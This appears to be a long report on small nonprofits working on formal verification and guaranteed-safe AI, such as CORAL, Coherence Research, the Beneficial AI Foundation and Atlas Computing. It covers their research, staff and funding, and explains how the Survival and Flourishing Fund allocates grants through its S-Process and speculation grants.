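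One of CORAL's main ideas, infra-Bayesianism, addresses a weakness in the usual theory of learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and shifts its confidence between them as evidence arrives. The standard guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. This is often impossible if the environment contains another agent of similar complexity, because a hypothesis that described the other agent exactly would have to include that agent's model of the first agent, which includes a model of the other agent, and so on. Researchers call this the grain of truth problem.

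An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case. Suppose an agent must choose between two suppliers. The first delivers 60% of orders on time. The second delivers between 40% and 90% on time, depending on decisions the agent can't predict. An agent that treated every figure in that range as equally likely would estimate 65% and choose the second supplier. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the first supplier's 60% with the second's worst case of 40% and chooses the first.

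The agent gets a guarantee that holds whatever the other party decides, and it doesn't need a complete model of that party. The drawback is that the agent may be too cautious. If the second supplier would have been on time 90% of the time, the agent has given up 30 percentage points. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst case is, and the argument for it is strong for a system that could do irreversible harm.

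In 2025 Kosoy announced two papers on the underlying mathematics, one on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory and the other on a form of online learning with ambiguous predictions. The research moves slowly partly because so few people do it. An update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the main overview of the field, reports more open problems ready for work than competent researchers to take them on. When the team was Kosoy and Alex Appel, Kosoy sought donations on the crowdfunding website Manifund to hire a third researcher, but raised nothing. In the year before that request, CORAL had spent about $400,000, which came from ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several other sources.

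### GLAIVE and Coherence Research

Jade Master, a mathematician who specialises in category theory, started both groups. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) took on one of ARIA's theory projects, which Master led with Zans Mihejevs. The n-Category Café's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) also names André Videla and Dylan Braithwaite as team members.

The project's subject was "categorical programming", which means writing programs directly in terms of the structures that category theory describes. Ordinary programming languages can already check that simple parts fit together. For example, if a sensor's output has the type Celsius and a controller accepts only Fahrenheit, code that connects them won't compile. Categorical programming aims to extend this kind of check to much richer structures, such as whole models of physical systems.

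ARIA now lists the project as closed, but GLAIVE went on to other work. It has a two-year grant from Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs research funds, to study machine-generated proofs. Braithwaite manages it. GLAIVE may not belong here, because Master calls it a "spin-off company" in *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, though a company can be a nonprofit.

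Master now leads Coherence Research, whose legal form is equally unclear. It has £279,000 from ARIA. The other team members are Braithwaite, Timotej Tomandl and Sean Watters, and two contractors who are experts in the mathematics the project needs have since joined.

Coherence Research works on a kind of world model called a Petri net. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. In a simple model of an epidemic, the places are "healthy", "infected" and "recovered", and each token represents a person. An infection takes one token from "healthy" and one from "infected" and puts two in "infected". A recovery moves one token from "infected" to "recovered".

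The version that Master's team studies is called a stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net. "Coloured" means that tokens carry data, such as a person's age or the amount of virus in their body. "Dynamic" means that these data can change continuously between events, and "stochastic" means that chance affects what happens. The same framework can describe self-driving cars, supply chains and power grids.

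Its flexibility makes it hard to verify. With 100 people and plain tokens, the epidemic has only 5,151 possible states, because all that matters is how many people are in each place. Once the tokens distinguish individuals, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, even before anyone adds ages or quantities of virus. No computer can check them one at a time. Master has two responses to this problem:

- The team has developed a Monte Carlo method, which relies on random sampling, and the modelling tool Petrinaut already uses it. Sampling gives statistical evidence and not a proof. If 10,000 independent simulations never run out of hospital beds, for example, one can be 95% confident that the probability of running out is below about 0.03%, provided that the model is right.
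- The team is also looking for theorems that let people analyse the parts of a net separately and combine the results. These would give stronger guarantees, but they are still to come.

The team also plans to generate a net from a description of the required behaviour, so that the net is correct by construction, rather than build a model and then check it. That would remove one source of error, though the description would still need validation. ARIA has extended the group's work into the last phase of the programme, which ends in November 2027.

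### The Beneficial AI Foundation

The Beneficial AI Foundation verifies real software, and of these groups, its choice of work is the most similar to Atlas's. Max Tegmark founded it with Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University, according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*. Tegmark also proposed provably safe systems with Omohundro in 2023. Cause IQ, a directory of US nonprofits, dates the foundation's formation to 2023 and lists no full-time employees. Civic Intelligence's listing of tax returns shows Tegmark as the foundation's unpaid president and treasurer in 2024.

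These records probably understate its present size. At a workshop in Paris in April 2026, five people besides Tegmark presented parts of the foundation's work, though it is unclear how many are employees. Its sources of income are also unclear. Besides spending money on research, it has made grants. Impala, a fundraising database, lists $360,300 in grants to two recipients in 2024, but this comes from an AI-generated summary and may be unreliable.

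The foundation's longest-running public example is curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in the language Rust that the messaging app Signal and the anonymity network Tor both use. The library does arithmetic with remainders after division by the prime number *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers are too big for a processor to handle in one piece, so the code splits each into five parts:

*N* = *a*₀ + 2⁵¹*a*₁ + 2¹⁰²*a*₂ + 2¹⁵³*a*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*a*₄

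The processor stores each part in 64 bits. A part should use only about 51 of them, but it may use more after a few additions. One function moves the excess from each part to the next. The top part has no next part, but its excess counts multiples of 2²⁵⁵, which is *p* + 19, so each multiple leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by *p*. The function therefore multiplies this excess by 19 and adds the result to the lowest part. This is fast, but a reader can't easily see that it is correct.

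*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) uses a function of this kind to show what a specification looks like. The input can be any five 64-bit numbers. The output must leave the same remainder as the input when divided by *p*, each of its five parts must stay below a limit, and so must the number as a whole. Without the limits, a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the specification. The limits are achievable because the binary digits of a 64-bit part beyond the lowest 51 form a number less than 2¹³, so every part of the output is below 2⁵¹ + 19 × 2¹³.

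People at the foundation write the specifications. Coding agents can write the proofs, and people then check that they are readable and easy to maintain. The foundation is verifying the library twice, once in Lean and once in Verus. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, an undated progress page, lists 607 functions for the Verus version. Of these, 84 have specifications, and 43 of those 84 also have complete proofs. These proofs do not cover attacks that measure running time, so they would not catch the leaked key in de Moura's example of the rewritten TLS library. They also rely on Verus, its solver and the Rust compiler.

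The foundation is building VeriLib, a set of tools that makes such gaps visible by mapping a project's functions and showing which have specifications, which have proofs and which still depend on an unproved assumption. This may be more useful to outsiders than any single proof, because a project can honestly call itself "verified" when only some of its functions are, and users have no quick way to find out which.

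The foundation's largest project is Signal Shot, a joint effort with Signal and the Lean FRO to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust code in Lean. A protocol proof assumes an attacker with specified powers, such as controlling the network or stealing some keys, and shows that certain messages stay secret anyway. A proof about code shows that each function computes what it should. Both are needed because correct code can still implement an insecure protocol, and bugs can make a secure protocol unsafe. The plan is to work on both at once, connect them in a later stage, and then deal with how whole conversations and combinations of protocols behave. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark promises "the first ever formally verified messaging app", but the plan covers only Signal's protocol and its shared library, which is much less than everything on a user's phone.

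### Bringing people together

Projects of this size need more people than a small nonprofit employs, so part of the foundation's work is recruiting. It ran the Paris workshop and a hackathon with the Lean FRO, and Bhargavan (2026) reports in *Software Verification in Lean* that they announced Signal Shot there as a challenge to the community. In the talk, Tegmark named 16 collaborators from universities, companies and other nonprofits, including Alexandre Rademaker of Atlas, and asked the audience to help fill in missing specifications and proofs.

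The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series run by Orpheus Lummis, only bring people together, so they fall outside the test. But they give a scattered field a regular place to compare results. In March 2026, for example, Theodore Ehrenborg of the Beneficial AI Foundation presented a benchmark for verifying software with language models. According to *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026), the benchmark has 7,141 tasks in Lean and 2,334 in Verus, which Ehrenborg believed made it the largest of its kind.

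The table compares the groups that pass the test, apart from Atlas, and the two whose legal form is in doubt.

| Group | Main activity | Staff | Main funders | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute and Topos Research UK | Tools and theory for modelling complex systems | Four on the ARIA project; total unclear | ARIA, DARPA, foundations, companies, individual donors | ARIA lists the project as active; completion of the DOTS thesis unclear |
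| CORAL | Theory of learning agents | Two when it sought a third; present number unclear | ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving; earlier also the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded until about the end of 2027 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Verified cryptography, verification tools, workshops | Six presented its work in April 2026; number of employees unclear | Unclear | Signal Shot under way in June 2026; later progress unclear |
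| Coherence Research | Theory of Petri nets as world models | Four, plus two contractors | ARIA | ARIA work continues until November 2027; nonprofit status unclear |
| GLAIVE | Study of machine-generated proofs | Braithwaite manages it; total unclear | Renaissance Philanthropy; earlier ARIA | ARIA project closed; end date of the current grant and nonprofit status unclear |

Adding up the staff column would overstate the size of the field, because some people are involved in more than one organization or project. Braithwaite belongs to both GLAIVE and Coherence Research. Kosoy leads CORAL, but ALTER pays her salary. Rademaker works for Atlas, is a technical lead of CSLib and collaborates on Signal Shot. Losing one of these people could set back two or three projects.

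## What has Atlas Computing done, and who has paid for it?

Atlas Computing is the easiest of these groups to study, because its accounts are public and its founder, Evan Miyazono, writes to supporters every few months. It has changed direction more than once since it began in October 2023. Together, the accounts and letters offer some evidence on whether a small nonprofit chooses its own work or does what funders will pay for.

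### A companion to ARIA's programme

Miyazono has a doctorate in applied physics and used to lead research at Protocol Labs, one of Atlas's first donors. According to Schmidt Sciences, he set up the company's research grants programme and directed several special projects. One was the Open Agency Architecture, the proposal that later became ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple had worked closely with him at Protocol Labs. PL Network's directory entry *Atlas Computing Initiative* describes Atlas's aim as an "ecosystem" for AI systems that can prove they are obeying the rules people set.

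When Atlas Computing introduced itself publicly in April 2024, it had no office and two staff, Miyazono and the software lead Daniel Windham. It planned to complement ARIA's research by building tools based on the same design, without waiting for ARIA's results, and by learning who wanted the tools and how to make them usable. Atlas expected government departments to adopt ARIA's eventual results much more readily if they already used simple versions of the tools for their own reviews.

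Atlas wanted to make formal methods cheaper with AI and to hold a competition in forecasting toxicity, modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. It wanted to show that a precise specification language can describe physical systems as well as software, and thought a list of measures of biological activity might serve as such a language.

In February 2024, Miyazono set four main goals for the year. He wanted to hold a 200-person conference on AI with provable safety properties, and to find money and a leader for the toxicity competition. He also wanted to convince at least one government official to help train more researchers, and to convince the US standards agency NIST that provable safety belonged among its approaches. In his updates from July 2024 onwards, he doesn't mention the competition or report success on the other three goals. The Guaranteed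 Safe AI Summit, which Atlas organised in March 2025, drew about 40 experts.

Atlas's first substantial product was a report on AI tools for people who use formal methods. In April 2024, Miyazono was finalising a contract for it with the Topos Institute and hoped to have a list of projects ready for engineers by May. The report came out in July, with support from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A contract followed for Windham and Shaowei Lin of Topos to build prototypes.

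### A specification tool and two departures

In the same summer, Atlas started a separate project on AI chips. Miyazono pointed out that inspectors can't watch every atom of uranium, but that comparable monitoring might be possible for AI chips. He took on Mehmet Sencan for three months to prototype "hardware-enabled governors", devices built into chips to enforce limits on their use. In the same message, he asked interested funders to get in touch.

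Miyazono (2024) wrote in *Atlas Computing* that by October 2024 Atlas had four people and expected one contractor to leave and work independently once he had funding. Atlas's hardware work has since become a separate company, Earendil, with Miyazono as a senior adviser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had run a special round for this kind of chip, lists two grants to Earendil: $778,000 for security layers and $564,000 for standards. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the main donor for both, and Blake Borgeson gave the rest. The total of $1,342,000 equals nearly two-thirds of everything Atlas's own ledger had recorded by April 2026.

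The staff who stayed worked on specifications. In October 2024 they had chosen their first prototype, which would test whether ordinary software developers could write and debug formal specifications with help from AI. The Schmidt Sciences grant then paid for the larger Specification IDE. Miyazono hired Jason Gross, a specialist in formal verification, for the grant's ten months. If the full $300,000 grant was for this project, it provided about $30,000 a month, roughly enough for two people at the salaries Atlas later advertised.

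Atlas had hired Gross as its one full-time specialist for the period of the grant, but Gross left early. By mid-April 2025, Miyazono had "spun out" Gross to pursue more ambitious projects in autoformalization, and Alexandre Rademaker and Lin had joined the tool's development part-time. Gross's departure could count as a success for a group that wanted to start new organisations, but it can't have helped the tool, because it left the work to two part-time people, one of whom worked on it only briefly.

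### A new strategy

In August 2025, Atlas Computing announced that it would shift its focus from its own tools to important, neglected problems connected with powerful AI. It would list the problems, possible solutions and the skills each solution would need, then make it easier for specialists to start work. A solution might be a start-up, a nonprofit, a think tank or a team inside an AI company. Atlas asked the public for ideas that a respected person in AI might agree were very important.

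At the same time, the US tax authority recognised Atlas as a charity in its own right, although Metagov, its fiscal host, still kept the public accounts the following April. Miyazono also became a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that develops and launches focused research organisations. He expected to do much of his formal verification and hardware work there, and said that work had been much of what he did at Atlas. Atlas hired Tzu Kit Chan as chief of staff, and Miyazono credited him with helping to form the new strategy.

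Miyazono had been writing a proposal for Convergent Research about the toxicity competition as early as February 2024. Convergent also drew on the same circle of funders as Atlas. SFF recommended $389,000 for it in 2022, with a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt as the receiving charity, and Good Ventures' *Convergent Research* records a May 2025 grant of $1.1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

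Hiring for the new strategy went slowly. In November 2025, Miyazono hoped a small group would start in December or January. In February 2026, he hoped it would start later that quarter, and he was still "deep in recruiting and fundraising". By then he described the aim as building organisations to remove the main obstacles to an "AI Resilient future". One list of starting points covered about 20 problems in cybersecurity alone.

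According to Atlas Computing's advertisement for these posts, *Field Strategist*, a new strategist would write at least two proposals for new organisations in the first six months. Each proposal would explain the risk and the remedy, name the best advisers and likely funders, and describe the founder it needed. It would also include statements from advisers that the solution was plausible, and from decision-makers that it would change what they did. With a recruiter's help, the strategist would then pitch the idea to possible founders and introduce one of them to funders. Atlas expected experienced staff to develop three to five organisations at once.

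This is a sensible way to avoid writing reports that nobody acts on, but it has little to do with formal methods. The first recruits would probably work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "epistemic security", which covers problems such as deepfakes and influence campaigns. The long list of useful experience doesn't include formal verification.

By April 2026, Atlas had not entirely given up formal verification. Its *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* used formal verification as the example of how the strategy should work. An engineer can prove that new software meets its specification without knowing what was wrong with the old version. This avoids a risk in the common proposal to have one AI find vulnerabilities and another repair them, which is that someone could steal the first AI and use it as a weapon. Gross had run experiments that suggested current AI was good enough for real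 progress, and had then left to start Theorem Labs. Miyazono was designing a focused research organisation with Convergent Research to build tools that generate and validate specifications. These tools would do the job of Atlas's Specification IDE on a larger scale and at another institution.

Atlas wanted to hire three to seven strategists at $140,000 to about $200,000 each, which would cost $420,000 to about $1.4 million a year before benefits. According to its ledger, it had $167,107 in April 2026, enough for one strategist's salary for a year unless it paid near the top of the range.

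Later that year, in its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,049,000 for Atlas from Tallinn and $727,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Only two organisations in the round had larger totals. The combined $2,776,000 is a third more than Atlas's ledger had recorded in two years, and would pay seven strategists at the highest salary for almost two years if Atlas spent it on nothing else. The recommendation is for general support, so Atlas would have wide freedom in how to use the money, though a separate charity, Convergent Research, would receive it. A recommendation is not a payment, and it is unclear how much of the money has reached Atlas or whether the strategists have started.

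### The FMxAI meetings

Atlas kept organising events throughout these changes, and this is now its clearest continuing contribution to formal methods. It helped with a small workshop in Berkeley in December 2024 on scaling up proofs with AI, and the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit followed three months later. It also planned a workshop in Ottawa for May 2025, next to a large software engineering conference, but postponed it to organise something bigger.

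That became FMxAI 2025, a meeting for people who work where formal methods and machine learning overlap, which Atlas had scheduled for the San Francisco Bay Area in early October. Miyazono reported that 70% of those who answered a survey would come again and highly recommend the event to colleagues. This is mildly encouraging, but he didn't give the number of respondents, and people who enjoyed a meeting are more likely to fill in its survey. A better test would be whether the meeting led participants to start projects together. He hoped for "a large collaboration" after the March summit, but he didn't report one in his later updates.

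By April 2026, Atlas had opened a separate account to manage reimbursements for a second FMxAI event in June. It is unclear how many people attended or what came of it. The account at least shows that Atlas still planned to work on formal methods after its strategy had shifted away from them.

### What the ledger shows

Atlas's accounts are on Open Collective, a website where groups publish their income and spending. In April 2026, Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* showed that the group had raised $2,070,077 and spent $1,902,970. It names these contributors:

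| Contributor | Amount | Share of total | First gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund | $805,000 | 38.9% | April 2024 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $360,000 | 17.4% | March 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | 14.5% | February 2025 |
| Protocol Labs | $250,000 | 12.1% | May 2024 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $170,000 | 8.2% | July 2024 |
| Amazon | $75,000 | 3.6% | February 2026 |
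| Good Forever Foundation | $40,000 | 1.9% | March 2025 |
| Banyan Collective | $16,000 | 0.8% | April 2024 |
| Jesse Han | $15,000 | 0.7% | March 2026 |
| Earendil | $13,450 | 0.6% | February 2025 |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $10,000 | 0.5% | April 2025 |
| Tzu | $1,316 | 0.1% | July 2025 |
| Others | $14,311 | 0.7% | |

The two largest contributors gave 56% of the money. Concentration across all contributors can be measured by summing the squares of their shares, which gives 1 for a single donor and 0.1 for ten equal donors. For Atlas the sum is about 0.23. Its inverse is 4.4, so Atlas's income was about as concentrated as if it had come from four or five equal donors.

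This calculation treats every name in the ledger as one donor, which is probably wrong. Silicon Valley Bank's fund, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy all handle donor-advised gifts, and together they account for 65% of Atlas's income. Any of them might have passed on gifts from several people, and one person might have given through more than one of them. If a single donor were behind the three largest of the four, Atlas's income would be as concentrated as if it came from 2.2 equal donors.

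Rich individuals probably supplied most of Atlas's money through donor-advised funds. The only individuals listed by name are Jesse Han and Tzu, apparently the chief of staff, who gave 0.8% between them.

The ledger gives each contributor's total and the date of the first gift, but not the purpose. It also includes money that Atlas passed on to others. Topos Institute's *Supporters*, for example, lists Atlas among the sources of its grants, along with ARIA and SFF. Adding up the incomes of all the groups in this field would therefore count some money twice.

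### Which grants lie behind the entries?

Some entries in the ledger are easy to match with other sources. Schmidt Sciences describes its grant on its website, and the first payment came shortly before Miyazono told supporters about the specification project. In February 2024, Miyazono mentioned $15,000 from Banyan Collective, close to the $16,000 in the ledger. Protocol Labs appears under its own name, and both the launch announcement and the July 2024 update acknowledge its support.

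The largest entry, $805,000 in gifts from Silicon Valley Bank's fund that began in April 2024, almost certainly comes from SFF. In February 2024, Miyazono told supporters that $800,000 was on its way in "speculation grants", which SFF's donors pay out before the main evaluation. Atlas's speculation grants for the 2024 round actually totalled $795,000. They came from Tallinn, and the receiving charity was the Metagovernance Project (Metagov), which hosts Atlas's accounts. The amount, timing and host all fit, though the ledger does not name Tallinn and the source of the remaining $10,000 is unknown.

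The evaluators in that round recommended only $184,000 for Atlas, less than a quarter of what it had already received. Atlas kept the difference but got no new money. These figures are hard to find in SFF's publications. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists "most" of the final recommendations but leaves Atlas out. It also mentions $0.85 million of speculation grants in excess of what the evaluators recommended, but seven other organisations account for all of that, so the total excludes Atlas too. It is unclear why. SFF's general list has no grant to Atlas in 2024 or 2025.

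Open Philanthropy gave Atlas Computing $100,000 to explore topics in technical AI safety and develop concrete proposals that someone might fund later. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* gives no award date, and Open Philanthropy does not appear in the ledger under its own name. No published source shows whether the grant was part of the gifts from Silicon Valley Community Foundation or Vanguard Charitable, which each gave more than $100,000, or whether Open Philanthropy paid it outside the ledger.

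Amazon may have given its $75,000 because of its obvious interest in Rademaker's port of its s2n-bignum library, which Miyazono announced in February 2026, the same month Amazon first gave. Amazon also had an interest in the FMxAI meeting planned for June, so the payment could have been sponsorship. The relationship predates the port, since Miyazono had found supporters of AI for formal verification at Amazon's cloud division two years earlier.

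No announced grant matches the rest of the money from Silicon Valley Community Foundation or Vanguard Charitable, the $10,000 from Daffy, or the $40,000 from the Good Forever Foundation. The Good Forever Foundation too may have been passing on someone else's money, since SFF uses it as the receiving charity for another researcher, James Payor. The four unmatched amounts total $580,000, or 28% of Atlas's income. Even if they include Open Philanthropy's grant, the source of nearly a quarter of the income is unknown.

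If Tallinn pays the 2026 recommendation in full, Atlas will depend more on him. He would then have provided about 59% of everything Atlas had ever raised (the ledger's total plus the new money), assuming the $795,000 was his. The measure of concentration would rise to 0.38, equivalent to having 2.6 equal donors. Moskovitz would come second with at least 15%, and probably a little more, because he is also the main donor behind Good Ventures, which funded Open Philanthropy's grants.

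### Did Atlas ever have an ARIA contract?

There is no evidence that ARIA has funded Atlas Computing. In April 2024, Atlas Computing stated that it had "received no funding from ARIA" and that Dalrymple was not an employee. Two years later, Open Collective doesn't list ARIA among Atlas Computing's named contributors. The unnamed contributors gave only $14,311 in total, which is too little to include a substantial contract.

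No ARIA money is known to have reached Atlas through the Topos Institute, which ARIA funded and which worked with Atlas. The known payments between Topos and Atlas went from Atlas to Topos. It is a little surprising that Atlas had no contract with ARIA, since Atlas planned its early work around ARIA's programme and its founder had helped develop the underlying proposal. Without a contract, Atlas lost no income when ARIA later cancelled part of the programme, although the cancellation removed some of the results Atlas had hoped to bring to users.

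### Why did the strategy change?

Miyazono's explanation, in August 2025, was that formal verification and hardware governance suited focused research organisations better than a group of Atlas's size. This fits his original plan. At its launch, Atlas expected to turn its first two projects into focused research organisations or start-ups once they had made progress, and then to look for the next problem. It also reserved the right to help start companies while remaining a nonprofit. Earendil and Theorem Labs had both already followed this pattern, so the 2025 strategy was partly a decision to make it regular practice.

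Funders' wishes also influenced Atlas's plans, as Miyazono openly acknowledged. In April 2025, he saw an "appetite" for large, well-funded efforts in hardware governance and formal verification, and wrote that Atlas was preparing proposals in response. In February 2026, he justified the new approach partly by noting that many grantmakers complain of a lack of suitable organisations to fund. Open Philanthropy's grant paid for exploring topics and writing proposals, which is similar to the new strategy, but without the grant's date it is unclear which came first. Atlas also had reason to change its approach because SFF's evaluators had valued it at less than a quarter of the funding it had already received.

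But Atlas doesn't seem to have chosen its strategy simply because funding was available, since the ledger doesn't show that the money came first. The only named contributors who first gave after August 2025 are Amazon and Jesse Han, who gave $90,000 between them, and Miyazono was still raising funds for the strategy six months after he announced it. The ledger doesn't date each gift, so earlier donors may also have given more after August. Still, Atlas appears to have spent many months pursuing a strategy that nobody had yet agreed to fund at the scale it required.

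Money seems to have had more influence on which projects survived. The hardware work received $1.3 million and became a company. The toxicity competition needed both money and a leader, and it stopped appearing in the updates. The Specification IDE had funding for ten months, after which Miyazono started designing its successor at an organisation that could raise more.

Progress in AI probably explains the least about why Atlas changed course. Gross's experiments did suggest that AI was ready for larger projects in formal verification, which would favour a bigger organisation than Atlas. But Miyazono didn't give competition from general-purpose models as a reason. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem in the VeriContest benchmark more than a year after the decision, so results like that can't have led Atlas to conclude that its specification tool was unnecessary.

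On balance, the founder's judgement best explains why Atlas changed direction, while funding better explains what happened to each project. But most of the evidence comes from Miyazono's letters, which he wrote partly to attract donors, so he had reason to present his plans as responses to problems rather than to available funding. The draft proposal and budget he was showing to funders in February 2026 would be better evidence of how far he had shaped the plan to suit them, but he shared these documents only semi-privately.

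## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose whom to support?

Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $184,000 for Atlas Computing in 2024 and almost $2.8 million in 2026. Atlas had changed its plans in between, but SFF's method makes large swings likely anyway, because the evaluators change from round to round and a single enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to secure a grant.

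### The S-Process

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The details have changed over the years, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the advice that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave applicants in 2026 describe much the same steps:

1. A nonprofit fills in an application, which SFF accepts at any time of year. It must have charitable status or a fiscal host that has it.
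2. SFF and the funder invite evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. Twelve took part in 2024 and twelve in 2025.
3. For each group that interests them, the evaluators state how much good a first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall.
4. The funder does the same for the evaluators, stating how much he would value letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. Software simulates how the money would flow from the funder, through the evaluators, to the groups.
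6. The evaluators discuss the result and change their figures, which become final when the last meeting ends.
7. The funder makes any last adjustments, SFF publishes the recommendations, and the funder pays.

The S-Process lets evaluators judge both how the groups rank and how much each should get. For example, an evaluator can hold that a group's first $50,000 would do more good than anything else in the round, but that its second $50,000 would do very little. An ordinary committee might instead score each application out of ten, which would rank the groups without showing how much to give each one.

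The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes the simulation as a series of turns in which each evaluator directs some money to the group they value most at that point.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and trusts two evaluators, Rosa and Tom, equally. They take turns directing $10,000 at a time. Each gives every group a score for its first $10,000, then subtracts two points for each $10,000 the group has already received from either of them.

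| Applicant | Rosa's first score | Tom's first score | From Rosa | From Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy institute | 10 | 4 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Training programme | 7 | 0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Software-proof group | 0 | 10 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Rosa spends her first two turns on the policy institute, where she values the first $10,000 at 10 points and the second at 8. Another $10,000 there would be worth only 6 to her, so she gives her third to the training programme, at 7. Her last two go to the institute, at 6, and the programme, at 5. Tom spends all five turns on the proof group. He also saw some value in the policy institute, but after Rosa's first two turns its next $10,000 is worth nothing to him.

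The proof group gets half the budget, although Rosa would have given it nothing. If every grant had needed both evaluators' approval, the group would have received nothing. Suppose Uma replaces Tom in the next round and agrees with Rosa about everything. The policy institute gets $50,000 and the training programme gets $40,000. The last $10,000 stays unspent because neither evaluator sees any value in giving it to the proof group, even though the group's work may be as good as it was a year earlier.

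The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its process is designed to generally favour what at least one evaluator is excited to fund over what all of them are excited to fund. This is a reasonable rule for research that few people can judge, since a majority of a mixed panel would seldom choose category theory over a well-known policy group. The drawback is that evaluators who see a weakness in an application can't stop one who doesn't from backing it. They can publicly mark their disagreement with a recommendation, but none of the published recommendations for formal-methods groups from 2023 to 2025 has such a mark.

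The method is less suited to groups that need a large minimum sum, because the software doesn't let an evaluator enter a value per dollar that rises as a group gets more money. For example, a group that needs $300,000 to hire two engineers may be able to do almost nothing with $30,000, so the later dollars are worth more than the early ones. The evaluators can discuss such cases, and the funder can correct for them at the end.

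The funder can also ignore the evaluators' figures. In late 2023, their figure for Max Tegmark's research group at MIT was $223,000, but Jaan Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own initiative (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is a long wait for a group with little money. SFF therefore lets people it calls speculators approve grants before the evaluators reach their conclusions. In 2022 it had about 20 speculators, with $4 million between them. By February 2025 it had about 40, with $20 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, and most groups have the money within a month of approval.

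SFF then sets the early money against the later award. If a group has received *Y* dollars from speculators and the evaluators recommend a total of *Z*, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

A group receives either its speculation grants or the amount the evaluators recommend, whichever is larger. In 2024, speculators gave the Topos Institute $120,000 and the evaluators recommended $213,000, so Topos was due another $93,000. Atlas kept all its speculation grants that year under the same rule, although they exceeded the evaluators' recommendation.

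Speculators have a reason to predict what the evaluators will like, because the evaluators' verdict determines how much the speculators can give away next. In SFF's own example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. In the next round, by the evaluators' figures, the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best use in the round. Tallinn chooses a factor by which to multiply that amount when refilling the speculator's budget. If he chooses three, the speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for the next grants. A speculator whose choices the evaluators rate poorly gets less back and has less influence afterwards.

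Speculators thus give unusual groups a second way to get funding, though a speculator who keeps backing groups that the evaluators dislike will run short of budget. Atlas probably had more than one supporter, since a typical speculator's budget is about $400,000. SFF's announcements don't name the people behind each grant, but its 18 publicly named speculators include David Dalrymple and Steve Omohundro, who both helped develop the idea of guaranteed safe AI. Applications from this field therefore reach at least two people who understand them well.

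Speculators also control entry to the main process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) was the first to require every applicant to request a speculation grant. By 2026, an applicant had to receive one to be guaranteed consideration. Evaluators can add an application that no speculator backed, but they rarely do, and over 95% of the applications in past rounds had a speculation grant. Many of these grants are only $10,000 or $20,000, so for some groups the place in the round is worth more than the money.

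### What formal-methods groups received

The table lists grants from 2023 to 2026 to small nonprofits that apply formal methods to AI safety. Where speculators gave more than the evaluators recommended, the table shows the larger sum because the nonprofit keeps it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the total for each round up to 2024.

| Round | Group | Amount | Named donor | Share of round |
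|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | Topos Institute | $69,000 | Tallinn | 0.3% |
| 2023, second half | Topos Institute | $70,000 (evaluators recommended $4,000) | Tallinn | 0.3% |
| 2023, second half | ALTER, for the research that CORAL now does | $339,900, through Lightspeed Grants | Tallinn | 1.6% |
| 2024 | Topos Institute | $213,000 | Tallinn | 1.0% |
| 2024 | Atlas Computing | $795,000 (evaluators recommended $184,000) | Tallinn | 3.8% |
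| 2025 | Topos Institute | $220,000, of which $20,000 depends on matching gifts | Tallinn | 0.6% |
| 2025 | CORAL | $140,000 | Tallinn | 0.4% |
| 2026 | Atlas Computing | $2,776,000 | Tallinn, $2,049,000; Dustin Moskovitz, $727,000 | 7–14% of the expected total |

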